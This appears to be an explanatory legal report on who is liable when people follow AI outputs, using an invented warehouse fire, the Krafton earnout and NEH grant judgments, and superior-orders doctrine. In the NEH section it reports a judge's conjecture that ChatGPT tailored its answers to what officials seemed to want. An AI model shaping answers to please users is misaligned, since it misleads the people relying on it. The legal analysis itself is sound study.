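# Who answers when people follow an AI system's instructions

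## The parties and the kinds of responsibility

AI systems now give people instructions at work. Dispatch software sends a warehouse worker to a particular bay, a diagnostic tool recommends chemotherapy to a doctor, and a planning system draws up a schedule that a manager carries out. A directive is an output that tells a person what to do, whether as an order, a recommendation or a plan. When someone follows a directive and harm results, several people and companies have usually contributed to it, and somebody has to work out which of them answers for it.

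England and Wales have no statute on liability for AI, so courts there must use general rules on contract, negligence and defective products. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement on how far those rules apply to harms that nobody intended. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that English law can largely cope without special rules for AI. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, is less confident. Its *AI and the Law* (2025) warns of "liability gaps", cases in which an AI system causes harm and no person or company is liable. The commission adds that such gaps may never appear, and that nobody is liable for plenty of harm that doesn't involve AI.

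### The warehouse case

An invented case illustrates most of the difficulties. A logistics firm runs its warehouse with an AI dispatcher bought from an AI company. The dispatcher tells a worker to store a pallet of oxidiser, a chemical that feeds combustion, beside the fuel. The worker doubts that the two should be stored together but obeys. The oxidiser leaks into the fuel and starts a fire, which spreads next door and does $1,000,000 of damage to a neighbour's property.

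The worker is the user, the person who acts on the directive. The logistics firm is the operator, the organisation that puts the AI to work and sets its task. The AI company is the developer, and the neighbour is the victim. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, points out that victims differ in how much say they had over the AI, and contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that an AI is involved in the treatment. The neighbour is closer to the patient, because the neighbour had no say in buying the dispatcher or placing the pallet.

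EU law uses other names for these roles. Under the AI Act's definitions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the logistics firm is a "deployer" because it uses an AI system under its own authority for something other than a personal, non-professional activity. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The AI company fits this definition, but so would a logistics firm that commissioned an AI dispatcher and ran it under its own brand. Calling a company "the customer" in a contract therefore does not determine its role. The Act also uses "operator" to cover providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others, but in this report the word means only the organisation that puts the AI to work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change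 the definitions of these three terms.

The developer may also be more than one company. The Law Commission describes a medical diagnostic system in which one firm trains the underlying model, a contractor adapts it to diagnosis, a data company helps prepare the examples, and a software house builds the program around it. If the warehouse dispatcher was built this way, the neighbour would have several possible defendants, possibly in different countries, and would have to show what duty each owed to a stranger.

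### Why nobody can sue the dispatcher

A defendant in a lawsuit or prosecution must have legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties. People and companies have it, but AI systems do not, so, according to the Law Commission, nobody can sue or prosecute them. A law that made an AI capable of crime would be of little use by itself because, as the trade news site Legal Futures reported from the commission's paper, someone would first have to find a way to impose a sanction on it.

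The position in the United States is the same, and some states are legislating to keep it that way. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as having enacted bans on AI personhood. Tennessee's bill was still pending in June, when *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) appeared. In Kentucky, state representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill that would prevent AI from being considered a person and stop anyone using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). These laws change little for now, because AI systems already had no rights or duties. Their main effect, as AI Frontiers explains, is to stop judges from recognising AI as a person later.

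AI Frontiers opposes the bans. It cites the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that an advanced AI able to own property and make contracts would have something to lose, and so a reason to obey the law. But Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank notes that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners could split a business into many of them, each with very little capital. If the dispatcher were a legal person with an empty bank account, the neighbour could win in court and still be $1,000,000 short. That seems a good reason to be cautious about relying on personhood for compensation, whatever its other merits. At present, the candidates for responsibility are the worker, the logistics firm and the AI company.

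### Guilt, liability and blame

The state brings a criminal case to punish. It must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and for most offences it must also prove a state of mind, such as knowledge, intention or recklessness. A victim brings a civil claim, usually for money, and has to prove it only on the balance of probabilities. People can assign moral blame without a court, and it does not follow from the outcome of either case. In the warehouse example, a prosecutor might fail to prove that the worker knowingly took a serious risk, but the neighbour might still win damages for carelessness. The worker's colleagues might put most of the blame on the manager who told everyone never to question the dispatcher.

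The state of mind has to belong to a person, which can make prosecution difficult. In the Law Commission's example, a company's AI writes to investors unchecked and learns that false statements sell more. Knowingly or recklessly making such statements to win investors is an offence in Britain, but nobody at the company knew of any particular lie. A prosecutor may also struggle to show recklessness, which would require that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. The warehouse case is easier in this respect because a worker carried out the directive that led to the fire. That also leaves the worker more exposed to a criminal charge, because the worker's doubts are evidence of awareness of the risk. A colleague who noticed nothing odd about the pallet would have a better answer to the charge.

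Civil liability mostly depends on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. Foreseeable harm is not enough. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that passes an enormous number of safety tests and then injures an infant while cleaning. Injury to a child is a foreseeable, if unlikely, risk of any machine that moves around a home, but a maker that took every reasonable precaution has breached no duty and owes no compensation. The logistics firm would be negligent if, for instance, it let the dispatcher assign storage bays for chemicals without checking for dangerous combinations.

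Strict liability is liability without proof of fault. If it applied to the dispatcher, the neighbour would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, and the AI company could not escape liability by showing that it had been careful. *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, in which the law firm Pinsent Masons discusses the taskforce's draft statement, describes strict liability as the exception in English law and negligence as the norm. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, strict liability applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a robot, and covers death, injury and damage to private property. It might cover a robot forklift that misplaced the oxidiser, but it would not cover software that only sends instructions to a worker.

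Under vicarious liability, an employer can also be liable for a worker's negligence in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The neighbour could therefore claim from the logistics firm for the worker's carelessness. SCL reports that, on the taskforce's reading, nobody is vicariously liable for an AI, because an AI has no duties to breach.

### Factual cause and legal cause

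Courts in English-speaking countries divide causation into two tests. For factual cause, they ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the warehouse, many things pass this test. The worker would have put the pallet elsewhere without the directive, and the directive would have had no effect if the worker hadn't obeyed it. The firm's decision to buy the dispatcher also passes.

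Legal cause, or proximate cause, narrows the set of factual causes, but it has no crisp definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the usual formulas (the cause must not be remote, the harm must not be unforeseeable, the route from one to the other must not be freakish) and calls them bromides. It gives the example of a man who stabs a woman, who then refuses medical treatment on religious grounds and dies. She would have lived if he had not stabbed her, but a court must still decide whether the stabbing legally caused her death. If the warehouse fire had delayed a train and made a passenger miss a job interview, the misplaced pallet would be a factual cause of the lost job but almost certainly not a legal one.

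For directives, the important part of the doctrine is that a later human act can break the chain. The operator and the developer may both want to argue that the worker's decision did so, but the conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy make this hard. The later actor must act independently of any motive the earlier party supplied and must be gravely at fault, usually by intending the harm and sometimes by recklessness. Negligence is not enough. The worker moved the pallet because the dispatcher said to, and on most readings was careless at worst. A worker who used the directive as an opportunity to burn the building down would break the chain.

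Proof is harder against parties further back in the chain. The neighbour can show that the directive led to the fire without knowing how the dispatcher works. But to win against the AI company in negligence, the neighbour must show that carelessness in building the dispatcher produced the directive, and the Law Commission warns that nobody may be able to say why an AI system gave a particular output. Herbosch thinks scholars exaggerate this difficulty. Patients suing their doctors have long had to prove that bad treatment worsened an illness whose course was uncertain anyway, and courts found ways to handle it. The comparison is fair as a matter of legal principle, but it is a weaker answer to the problem of expense, since the neighbour would need costly experts and the AI company may protect the technical details as trade secrets.

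### Justification, excuse and mistake

A person who admits doing something harmful can defend it with a justification or an excuse. *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law* begins with possible answers to the question "Why did you hit him?" One person replies that the man was strangling them. This is a justification, an attempt to show that hitting him was the right thing to do. Another person offers an excuse, conceding the wrong but asking for understanding because they lost their temper after an afternoon of provocation. Ferzan (2011), in *Justification and Excuse*, explains that both defences come after an admission or finding that the defendant committed the offence, and that excuses concern how far the person is to blame.

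The worker would be justified in putting the oxidiser next to the fuel for a minute if the only other free bay was already burning and this was the least dangerous choice. The worker would at most be excused if a supervisor had threatened violence against anyone who disobeyed the dispatcher. "The AI told me to" is also an excuse, because an instruction does not make it right to put an oxidiser next to fuel.

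Whether an act is justified or merely excused also affects other people. The encyclopedia entry *Excuse* discusses the defence of escaping from intolerable prison conditions, which some American courts began to accept in the 1970s, and notes that the guards' position depends partly on whether the escape is justified or excused. In the warehouse, a colleague who saw the worker carrying the pallet to the fuel ought to let it happen if the worker was justified, but ought to step in if the worker merely had an excuse.

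A mistake of fact is a false belief about the situation, as when the dispatcher lists the oxidiser as detergent and the worker believes it. Such a belief can defeat a criminal charge, since a worker who thinks the drums hold detergent does not know that they are creating a fire risk. In everyday speech this is an excuse, but strictly it denies part of the offence. A mistake of law is a false belief about what the rules allow, as when the worker knows what is on the pallet but trusts the dispatcher's statement that the fire code permits it there. Courts in England and the United States generally reject that defence, with some exceptions. A single directive can cause both kinds of mistake, so it matters which sentence the worker relied on. It also matters how firmly the worker believed it, and this worker had doubts.

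### The order of the questions

Someone who has to decide the warehouse case, or to write the contracts and procedures before there is one, can take it in this order:

1. What did the AI tell the user, and what authority did it have?
2. Does obedience, or reliance on the AI's apparent expertise, excuse the user?
3. What did the operator owe, and did it fall short?
4. What did the developer owe, and did it fall short?
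5. How should those who are liable divide the loss?
6. Who deserves moral blame, and how much?

The wording and the authority come first because the second question depends on them. For example, a worker whose contract requires them to obey the dispatcher is in a different position from one who may ignore it. The loss can be divided only once it is clear who is liable.

The middle questions need separate answers. The firm and the AI company are each liable only on grounds that apply to them, so a complete excuse for the worker does not by itself make either of them liable. The excuse can also make the neighbour's position worse. If the worker was excusably deceived and took all the care one could expect, the worker was not negligent. The firm then cannot be vicariously liable for the worker's negligence, and the neighbour must prove that the firm or the AI company was itself at fault.

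The firm that gave the dispatcher its task can still be liable if the worker was negligent, or if the dispatcher was defective and the firm ignored earlier warnings about the defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when several people's acts combine to cause one harm, Anglo-American law can hold each of them liable for all of it. The neighbour may therefore be able to claim from three parties. If all three took reasonable care and no strict liability applies, the neighbour or the neighbour's insurer bears the $1,000,000 loss.

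## Establishing what the AI said and what authority it had

An investigator of the warehouse fire would start with the exact words on the worker's screen. "Store in bay 14" is an instruction, "Bay 14 is free" is a statement of fact, and "Bay 14 suggested, check hazard label" leaves the decision to the worker. The investigator would also want anything the worker typed in reply, the software version running that day, the rules the logistics firm had given the dispatcher, and what the firm had told its staff about disobeying the dispatcher.

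The wording of a directive does not settle how much authority it had, since the same message can be an order in one warehouse and a suggestion in another. Software has no authority of its own, so any authority an AI dispatcher has comes from the firm, perhaps through employment contracts or through a manager who disciplines people for ignoring it.

### Commander, adviser, source or instrument

An AI acts as a commander when the user must follow its output or face a penalty, as often happens with systems that manage workers. It acts as an adviser when it recommends something the user is free to reject. It acts as a source of information when it supplies a fact and the user decides what to do about it. It acts as an instrument when the user has already chosen the aim and the method and the AI only does part of the work, such as sorting a list.

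These distinctions affect which excuse a user can try, though they are not legal categories. A user may plead obedience if the AI acted as a commander, reliance if it acted as an adviser, and mistake of fact if it supplied a wrong fact. A user who employed the AI as an instrument that worked as intended has little to plead, because it did what the user wanted.

One of six tests that help to classify a directive is who chose the aim. The logistics firm decided that pallets should go wherever the dispatcher sends them, and the worker had no say. A person who comes to a chatbot with a goal is looking for an adviser or an instrument.

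The AI's authority also depends on what would have happened to someone who refused its instructions. Workplace practice matters more here than the staff handbook. If the handbook lets workers override an AI dispatcher but everyone who does so loses shifts, the dispatcher's instructions are in effect orders.

The investigator should also ask whether the user could check the output and how much time they had to do it, since a worker who can read a hazard label but has twenty seconds per pallet can't check much. The way the system presented its output matters too, because users are less likely to check a location labeled "Safety-approved location" than one labeled "AI suggestion, may contain errors."

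The last test is whether the AI's answer changed what the user already meant to do. If the worker was going to leave the oxidiser by the fuel anyway, the answer did not influence the decision, though it may still be useful evidence.

The tests can give conflicting results. The consequences of refusing are the best guide to whether something was an order or advice, while who chose the aim best distinguishes an adviser from an instrument. Two American judgments from 2026 describe real exchanges in enough detail to apply the tests.

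### Krafton and the $250 million earnout

In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that made the underwater game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million and promised an earnout of up to $250 million more, depending on the studio's revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, reaching the full amount at about $150 million. The contract left the two founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of the studio, including its launch dates. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct, such as intentional dishonesty.

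This account of what followed comes from Vice Chancellor Will's judgment in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (2026), in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In May 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that an August release of *Subnautica 2* would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Krafton's analysis valued the studio at about $93.5 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover" and began to consider firing the three men.

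On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that even a dismissal with cause would probably leave the earnout payable, and could lead to a lawsuit and damage the company's reputation. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel".

He carried on. At ChatGPT's suggestion he set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked what Krafton should do if there was no deal, and ChatGPT produced a strategy with these main parts:

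- present the dispute in public as a matter of quality and fans' trust
- lock down the publishing rights and access to the code
- prepare a legal defence, with memoranda on the contract and a log of all communications
- offer key staff packages to stay, and line up replacements
- combine hard pressure with incentives, so that moderates at the studio would push for a compromise

Will found that Krafton followed most of this over the next month. It sent the founders a legal letter on 10 June. Two days later it falsely claimed, in a message on the studio's websites, that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again. It also locked the studio out of its publishing account on Steam, the main online shop for its PC games. On 27 June Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy, wrote to Kim that a takeover might be easier than a deal. Kim replied, "Set a date." The dismissal letters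 went out on 1 July.

ChatGPT was a source of information when it described the earnout as hard to cancel and an adviser when it drew up the strategy. It was never a commander, because Kim already had his aim, could have closed the chat without consequence, and had a legal department and several weeks to think. It probably influenced his methods but not his purpose, though this is harder to judge. He already wanted to avoid paying and was considering dismissals, but ChatGPT suggested the task force, and the lockout on Steam closely matched its advice. Krafton was still liable, and nothing in the opinion suggests that the company tried to blame the chatbot.

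### How the messages proved a pretext

Although a company can break a contract without meaning to, Kim's motives mattered because Krafton changed its reasons for the dismissals. The dismissal letters gave only one reason, that the three men intended to release the game too early. During the lawsuit, Krafton dropped this as a ground and argued instead that the founders had secretly stopped doing their jobs and that all three men had downloaded large amounts of company data.

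Delaware law restricts an employer's ability to change its grounds after a dismissal. An employer that knew of a ground before the dismissal and did not use it has normally given it up. An employer that discovers misconduct afterwards must prove that the misconduct was serious enough under the contract and that it would have dismissed the person for that alone. The second requirement depends on what Krafton's executives were thinking in the summer of 2025. Their messages and the ChatGPT strategy pointed to the earnout as their motive, and Will concluded that Krafton had searched for a pretext.

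The AI material strengthened this case but didn't decide it alone. Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles for months. The judge thought the downloads were wrong, but found that the men were trying to protect the studio's work and did not intend to deceive. Krafton would therefore have lost on the wording of the contract even if Kim had never used ChatGPT.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat about cancelling the earnout. The court learned what ChatGPT had said about cancelling because Kim had told Park on Slack, an office messaging service, that it now "starts to answer" that cancellation is difficult. The court had the strategy because Kim had shared it with Yoon. The wording of the Slack message hints that earlier answers were more encouraging, but without the log nobody can tell whether Kim had kept asking until he got something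 he could use.

Will reinstated Gill with control over the game's release and ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam. She extended the earnout period by 258 days, to 15 September 2026, and let the sellers extend it further, to March 2027. She did not reinstate the founders, who had already handed Gill control of the studio's operations.

The March judgment did not order Krafton to pay the earnout. A second phase of the case was to decide whether Krafton owed damages and whether its primary purpose had been to deprive the sellers of their money. The ChatGPT records would have mattered more in that phase, because Krafton's purpose had to be proved, but it never reached judgment. On 1 July 2026 Krafton disclosed, without giving the terms, that the parties had settled and the sellers had withdrawn the suit (문, 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*). Gill stepped down again as part of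 the settlement, and the game's developers will get larger bonuses (Wilson, *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*). *不想發2.5億獎金 遊戲執行長聽ChatGPT裁員...奪權大戰落幕* (楊, 2026) puts the staff's bonuses at the full $250 million, but it also wrongly describes the March judgment as having ordered the payment.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, archives and teaching in subjects such as history and literature. In April 2025 officials ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. In May 2026 Judge McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for the grant holders in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* without a trial, because the important facts were not in real dispute.

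The officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body in the president's executive office that looked for spending to cut. Neither had experience awarding grants. NEH staff had already rated grants from the Biden years by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and similar subjects. Fox went back to the grants staff had marked "not applicable" and looked for reasons to end them.

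Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". He told it to begin with yes or no and explain its answer, all in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a project to digitise old medical books with paper flaps, on the ground that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". It classed a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust as DEI because the film would amplify "marginalized voices". McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is conjecture, and the wording of the question explains a good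 deal, because it included "at all" and did not define DEI, so much work in the humanities would qualify.

Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets that listed grants for termination. When the grant holders sued, the government suggested that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing and not its own. McMahon still held that the terminations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. She said the government had made the classifications "using ChatGPT".

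The tests support that description. Fox chose the aim, wrote the question and decided what to do with the answers. He could have read the applications, and nobody would have punished him for ignoring ChatGPT. DOGE had created the urgency itself. Fox told the NEH in writing that there was "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied none and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

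The answers also probably changed little. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the objective was a "clean slate", and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, so a "no" from ChatGPT would probably not have saved many others. ChatGPT was a tool here, and it mainly supplied a column of reasons for decisions that the officials were already inclined to make.

### When advice is really an order

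The same case also contains a directive between people that is much easier to misclassify. The president's executive orders made DOGE's teams advisers to the heads of agencies, and in separate litigation the government told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". Congress had given the NEH's chairperson the power to award its grants, so on paper McDonald made the decisions with DOGE's advice.

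McDonald asked Fox to spare the grants whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the termination notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from addresses outside the agency's official channels. McDonald later testified that he had made the final decisions, but he could not explain why some grants were kept and others terminated. McMahon found that DOGE had made the decisions and had no legal power to do so.

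McDonald's position looks like that of someone under orders. Fox had told him that the terminations would go ahead within days and that DOGE would "prefer that you remain on our side". An investigator who relied only on the executive orders would have recorded what Fox said as advice.

Companies can mislabel an AI's directives. A logistics firm may call its AI dispatcher "decision support" in the contract and still penalise every worker who departs from its instructions. Workers can also mislabel suggestions, since someone who freely followed one has a reason to call it an order after an accident. The best evidence is usually what happened when somebody refused an instruction. If workers overrode the dispatcher every week without trouble, it was giving advice. If nobody ever did, the investigator needs to find out whether they were afraid to or saw no reason to.

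Another mistake is to assume that the AI had the same role for everyone who handled its output. For Fox, ChatGPT was an instrument. McDonald saw its answers in a column headed "DEI Rationale" in a spreadsheet from DOGE, and nobody told him that a chatbot had written them. He testified that he did not think AI was a suitable tool for choosing which grants to end, so knowing this might have changed how he read the list. The AI's role therefore needs to be assessed at each handover. If a shift manager copies the AI dispatcher's suggestions into a signed memo, the workers receive an order from a manager and do not know that an AI suggested it.

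Roles also change within one conversation, as they did when Kim moved from asking about the earnout to asking for a plan. A notice that a chatbot is "for information only" may be accurate for its early answers but plainly wrong for later ones.

### Chat records as evidence of state of mind

A person's use of an AI can leave an unusually direct record of what they knew and wanted. Kim's messages to Park prove that he had heard about the difficulty before he acted, and the strategy he requested is evidence of his motive. Fox's spreadsheet pairs a standard question with hundreds of one-line answers, which is evidence of a lack of review, and his testimony confirmed that he had looked no further.

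Such records may not come to light by themselves. The government at first gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the NEH terminations, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a complete record, it produced about 3,700 more. In 2025, before the grant holders had seen this material, she found that they were not yet likely to win their claim that DOGE acted without legal authority. The new documents and the officials' testimony helped them win it. The ChatGPT material was one part of that evidence, most of which concerned DOGE's control over the list.

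A chat log records what a person asked and what the AI answered, but not whether the person read the answer or believed it. Someone who asks how to cancel a payment may be planning to cancel it, or may want to confirm that they can't. The inference about Kim was safe because his other messages expressed the same wish and Krafton's conduct matched the plan within weeks. A single question without matching conduct afterwards would prove very little.

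Users may also expect these conversations to stay private. In *United States v. Heppner*, another federal case in New York, a defendant tried to keep his exchanges with an AI from prosecutors. Deleting such conversations is risky because copies and references tend to survive in other people's messages, and a judge may wonder what else the conversations contained.

An operator that wants to reconstruct a directive later should keep the user's inputs, the outputs as they appeared on the screen, the software version, and a record of every override and what happened to the person who made it. In the warehouse, these records could hurt both the worker and the firm. Suppose the worker had typed "Isn't that next to the fuel?" and the dispatcher had repeated the instruction. The question would prove that the worker saw the danger and that the firm's system had received a warning before the fire.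 The firm would have to explain why nobody acted on it.

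## Testing the excuse of obeying orders

The warehouse worker's simplest defence is that they obeyed the dispatcher's order. This would probably fail, because English criminal law has no general defence of obeying an employer. Soldiers have a better case, because they are legally required to obey orders and can be punished if they refuse. Military law is therefore a useful test for AI directives. If obeying a machine would not excuse a soldier, it is unlikely to excuse a warehouse worker.

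### From Leipzig to the Rome Statute

After the First World War, Germany's supreme court in Leipzig tried a small number of Germans for war crimes. The military code of 1872 normally made the superior alone responsible for a criminal order, but a subordinate who knew the order called for a crime was punishable too. In 1921 the court acquitted Karl Neumann, a U-boat commander who had sunk the British hospital ship *Dover Castle*. His superiors had told him the Allies were using hospital ships for military purposes, and he believed the order to attack was lawful. The same year the court convicted Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt, officers of another U-boat, for helping to attack survivors of the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* in their lifeboats. They had acted on their commander's order, but the court held that everyone knew such an order was criminal.

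The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis after the Second World War, was stricter. Under Article 8, having acted on orders could reduce a defendant's punishment but not free him from responsibility.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), restored a narrow defence. Article 33 starts from the rule that an order does not excuse a crime. It makes an exception only if all three of these conditions hold:

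1. The person had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior in question.
2. The person did not know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence of obeying orders is mainly useful to people accused of war crimes.

Some scholars see Article 33 as a retreat from Nuremberg. Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, argues that courts had applied much the same test all along. The Nuremberg defendants were senior men accused of atrocities, and nobody in their position could have thought the orders lawful. But in the High Command case of 1948, American judges did not hold German generals responsible for using prisoners of war to build fortifications, because the law was unclear. Vallini's account fits the verdicts well, although the wording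 of Article 8 contains no such exception.

### Orders that mislead and orders that compel

An order can lead someone into a crime in two ways, which Vallini calls guidance and coercion. Under guidance, people commit the crime because they believe what the order says about what is true or allowed. Under coercion, they may carry out the order from discipline or fear even though they know it is wrong. Most real orders involve some of both.

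Guidance can cause a mistake of fact. Vallini's example is a pilot who bombs a site that a superior has described as a missile depot, when only civilians live there. The pilot does not intend to kill civilians and so has not committed the war crime of attacking them. The defence would be the same if the mistake had come from misreading a map. The order matters only as good evidence that the pilot believed the site was a missile depot.

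A mistake of law is harder to excuse. A soldier who knows he is facing prisoners, but thinks an order makes it legal to shoot them, understands what he is doing. International criminal law exists partly to stop people from accepting such permission, so Article 33 excuses the mistake only when the order was not obviously illegal.

Vallini, drawing on work such as Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, describes how military training produces "instinctive obedience", an almost automatic response to commands. He treats this as the reason Article 33 is more forgiving than the ordinary rules on mistakes of law. Even so, Article 33 does not excuse a soldier who knows that the order is criminal.

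A soldier in that position needs the separate defence of duress. Article 31 of the Rome Statute requires a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious injury, to the accused or someone else. The accused must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one avoided. Dražen Erdemović, a Bosnian Croat who served in the Bosnian Serb army and shot prisoners near Srebrenica in 1995, said his superiors had threatened to kill him along with the victims if he refused. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, by three judges to two, that duress could never fully excuse a soldier for killing innocent people. Antonio Cassese, one of the dissenters, would have left the defence open to a soldier who first refused a plainly unlawful order and gave in only when someone threatened his life. The Rome Statute does not absolutely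 bar duress as a defence to killing.

Duress does not require a superior. Under Article 31, the threat can come from other people or from circumstances beyond the person's control, so a threat from a machine could in principle qualify. But an AI dispatcher that cuts the shifts of disobedient workers does not threaten anyone with death or serious bodily harm, so a worker who obeyed it could not claim duress. The worker could still ask a judge to consider the pressure in sentencing.

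### Whether anyone can owe obedience to a machine

The first condition of Article 33 is the hardest for an AI directive to meet. The accused must have been obliged to obey a "Government" or a "superior". Software is neither, because it holds no rank or office. In the 2024 judgment against Al Hassan, a member of the Islamist police in Timbuktu, the ICC also limited which human superiors count. According to Vallini, it held that a civilian hierarchy qualifies only if it resembles a military one. On that reading, the hierarchy in an ordinary warehouse would not qualify, however strict its managers were.

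Vallini cites the Italian case of a captain who obeyed someone with no real authority. His civilian ship, the *Asso 28*, rescued 101 people from a makeshift boat in the Mediterranean. The captain then took them back to Libyan waters on the instructions of a man who presented himself as a Libyan customs officer, without contacting the proper authorities. Italy's supreme court upheld his conviction in 2023. An AI that addresses workers like a supervisor has no more right to be obeyed than the supposed customs officer had.

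Courts also have a reason of principle not to treat the AI as a superior. When a court excuses a soldier, it can still convict the officer who gave the order, and under the Rome Statute ordering a crime is itself a ground of liability. If an AI could count as the superior, a court could excuse the soldier and have nobody above the soldier to hold responsible.

The position changes if a human superior orders staff to follow the system, because the soldier then has a legal duty to obey, owed to the officer rather than the system. The ICC's definition of an order covers implied demands and demands on whole groups, so "strike every target on the system's list" would count. The extent of the duty depends on the order's wording. If the officer allows no exceptions, the soldier has a stronger claim to have acted under orders, and the officer is closer to having ordered whatever the system produces.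 If the officer says "follow the system unless you have reason to doubt it", a soldier who had doubts cannot say that the order required the strike.

Such a standing order may also be lawful in general but lead to a crime in one case. Vallini discusses a similar case in which a superior lawfully orders a subordinate to transport weapons, and the subordinate leaves them where murderous mercenaries can take them. The superior did not order that crime. An officer who told staff to use a well-tested system could likewise argue that they did not order a crime that resulted from a freak output, but this argument would be much weaker after reports of similar errors.

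National law can be more generous than the Rome Statute. In Australia, as Walker-Munro explains in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, members of the forces have a defence for obeying an unlawful order if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that it was unlawful. Walker-Munro argues that this rule still applies when an order rests on a machine's output, but that soldiers will have to learn how the machine reaches its recommendations to know when to question it.

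### When the reasons are hidden

The second condition of Article 33 concerns what the person actually knew. An AI that presents an unlawful act as routine makes genuine ignorance more likely. For example, a system that displays "approved under the laws of war" beside each target would encourage the user to stop asking whether the attack is lawful.

The third condition is an objective test. The ICC asks whether a reasonable person in the circumstances would have found the illegality obvious. Vallini thinks the person's role and training should count, so a lawyer who checks targets ought to notice more than a recruit.

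An order from an opaque AI system can be manifestly unlawful even if nobody knows the reasons for it, so opacity does not guarantee that this condition is met. The officers who fired on the lifeboats did not need to know why their commander wanted the survivors dead to see that the order was unlawful. An AI directive to shoot people who have surrendered would be just as clearly unlawful.

Other orders are lawful or unlawful depending on facts that the person carrying them out can't see. "Strike the building at these coordinates" is lawful if the building is an arms depot and unlawful if it is only a shelter. In the second case the order is not manifestly unlawful, but a soldier who believes the building is a depot hardly needs Article 33, because he has made a mistake of fact. Most wrong AI targeting recommendations are probably of this kind.

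In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco (2023) examines how far this mistake protects an operator. Under the Rome Statute, an operator who wrongly trusts a machine will usually lack the knowledge and intent that the crime requires. The belief must be honest but need not be reasonable, although judges may doubt that a very unreasonable belief was honest. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, which could cover an operator who foresaw that the machine might be wrong and went ahead. A country whose law punishes negligence could go further and convict an operator who never thought about the risk but should have.

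The warehouse case is closer to the second kind of law. Prosecutors in an ordinary court could charge the worker with an offence of recklessness or negligence. The worker suspected that the oxidiser did not belong beside the fuel, and the danger was printed on the hazard label. The worker did not need to understand the opaque calculation behind the directive to see the problem.

### Military decision-support systems

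A military decision-support system analyses data such as drone footage and intercepted calls and recommends targets or plans. People formally make the decision, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The difference can be small. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery wrongly classified a British aircraft as an Iraqi missile. The operators had about a minute to decide, trusted the classification and fired, killing both crew members. Coco discusses this as an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine despite other available information.

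Israel's systems in Gaza are the best-known recent example, but what Israel acknowledges differs from what others allege. The Israeli military has said it uses a system called Gospel to help intelligence staff propose targets quickly. It has described another, Lavender, as a database for cross-checking intelligence about members of armed groups. It denies using AI to identify people as militants and says its analysts must examine each target independently.

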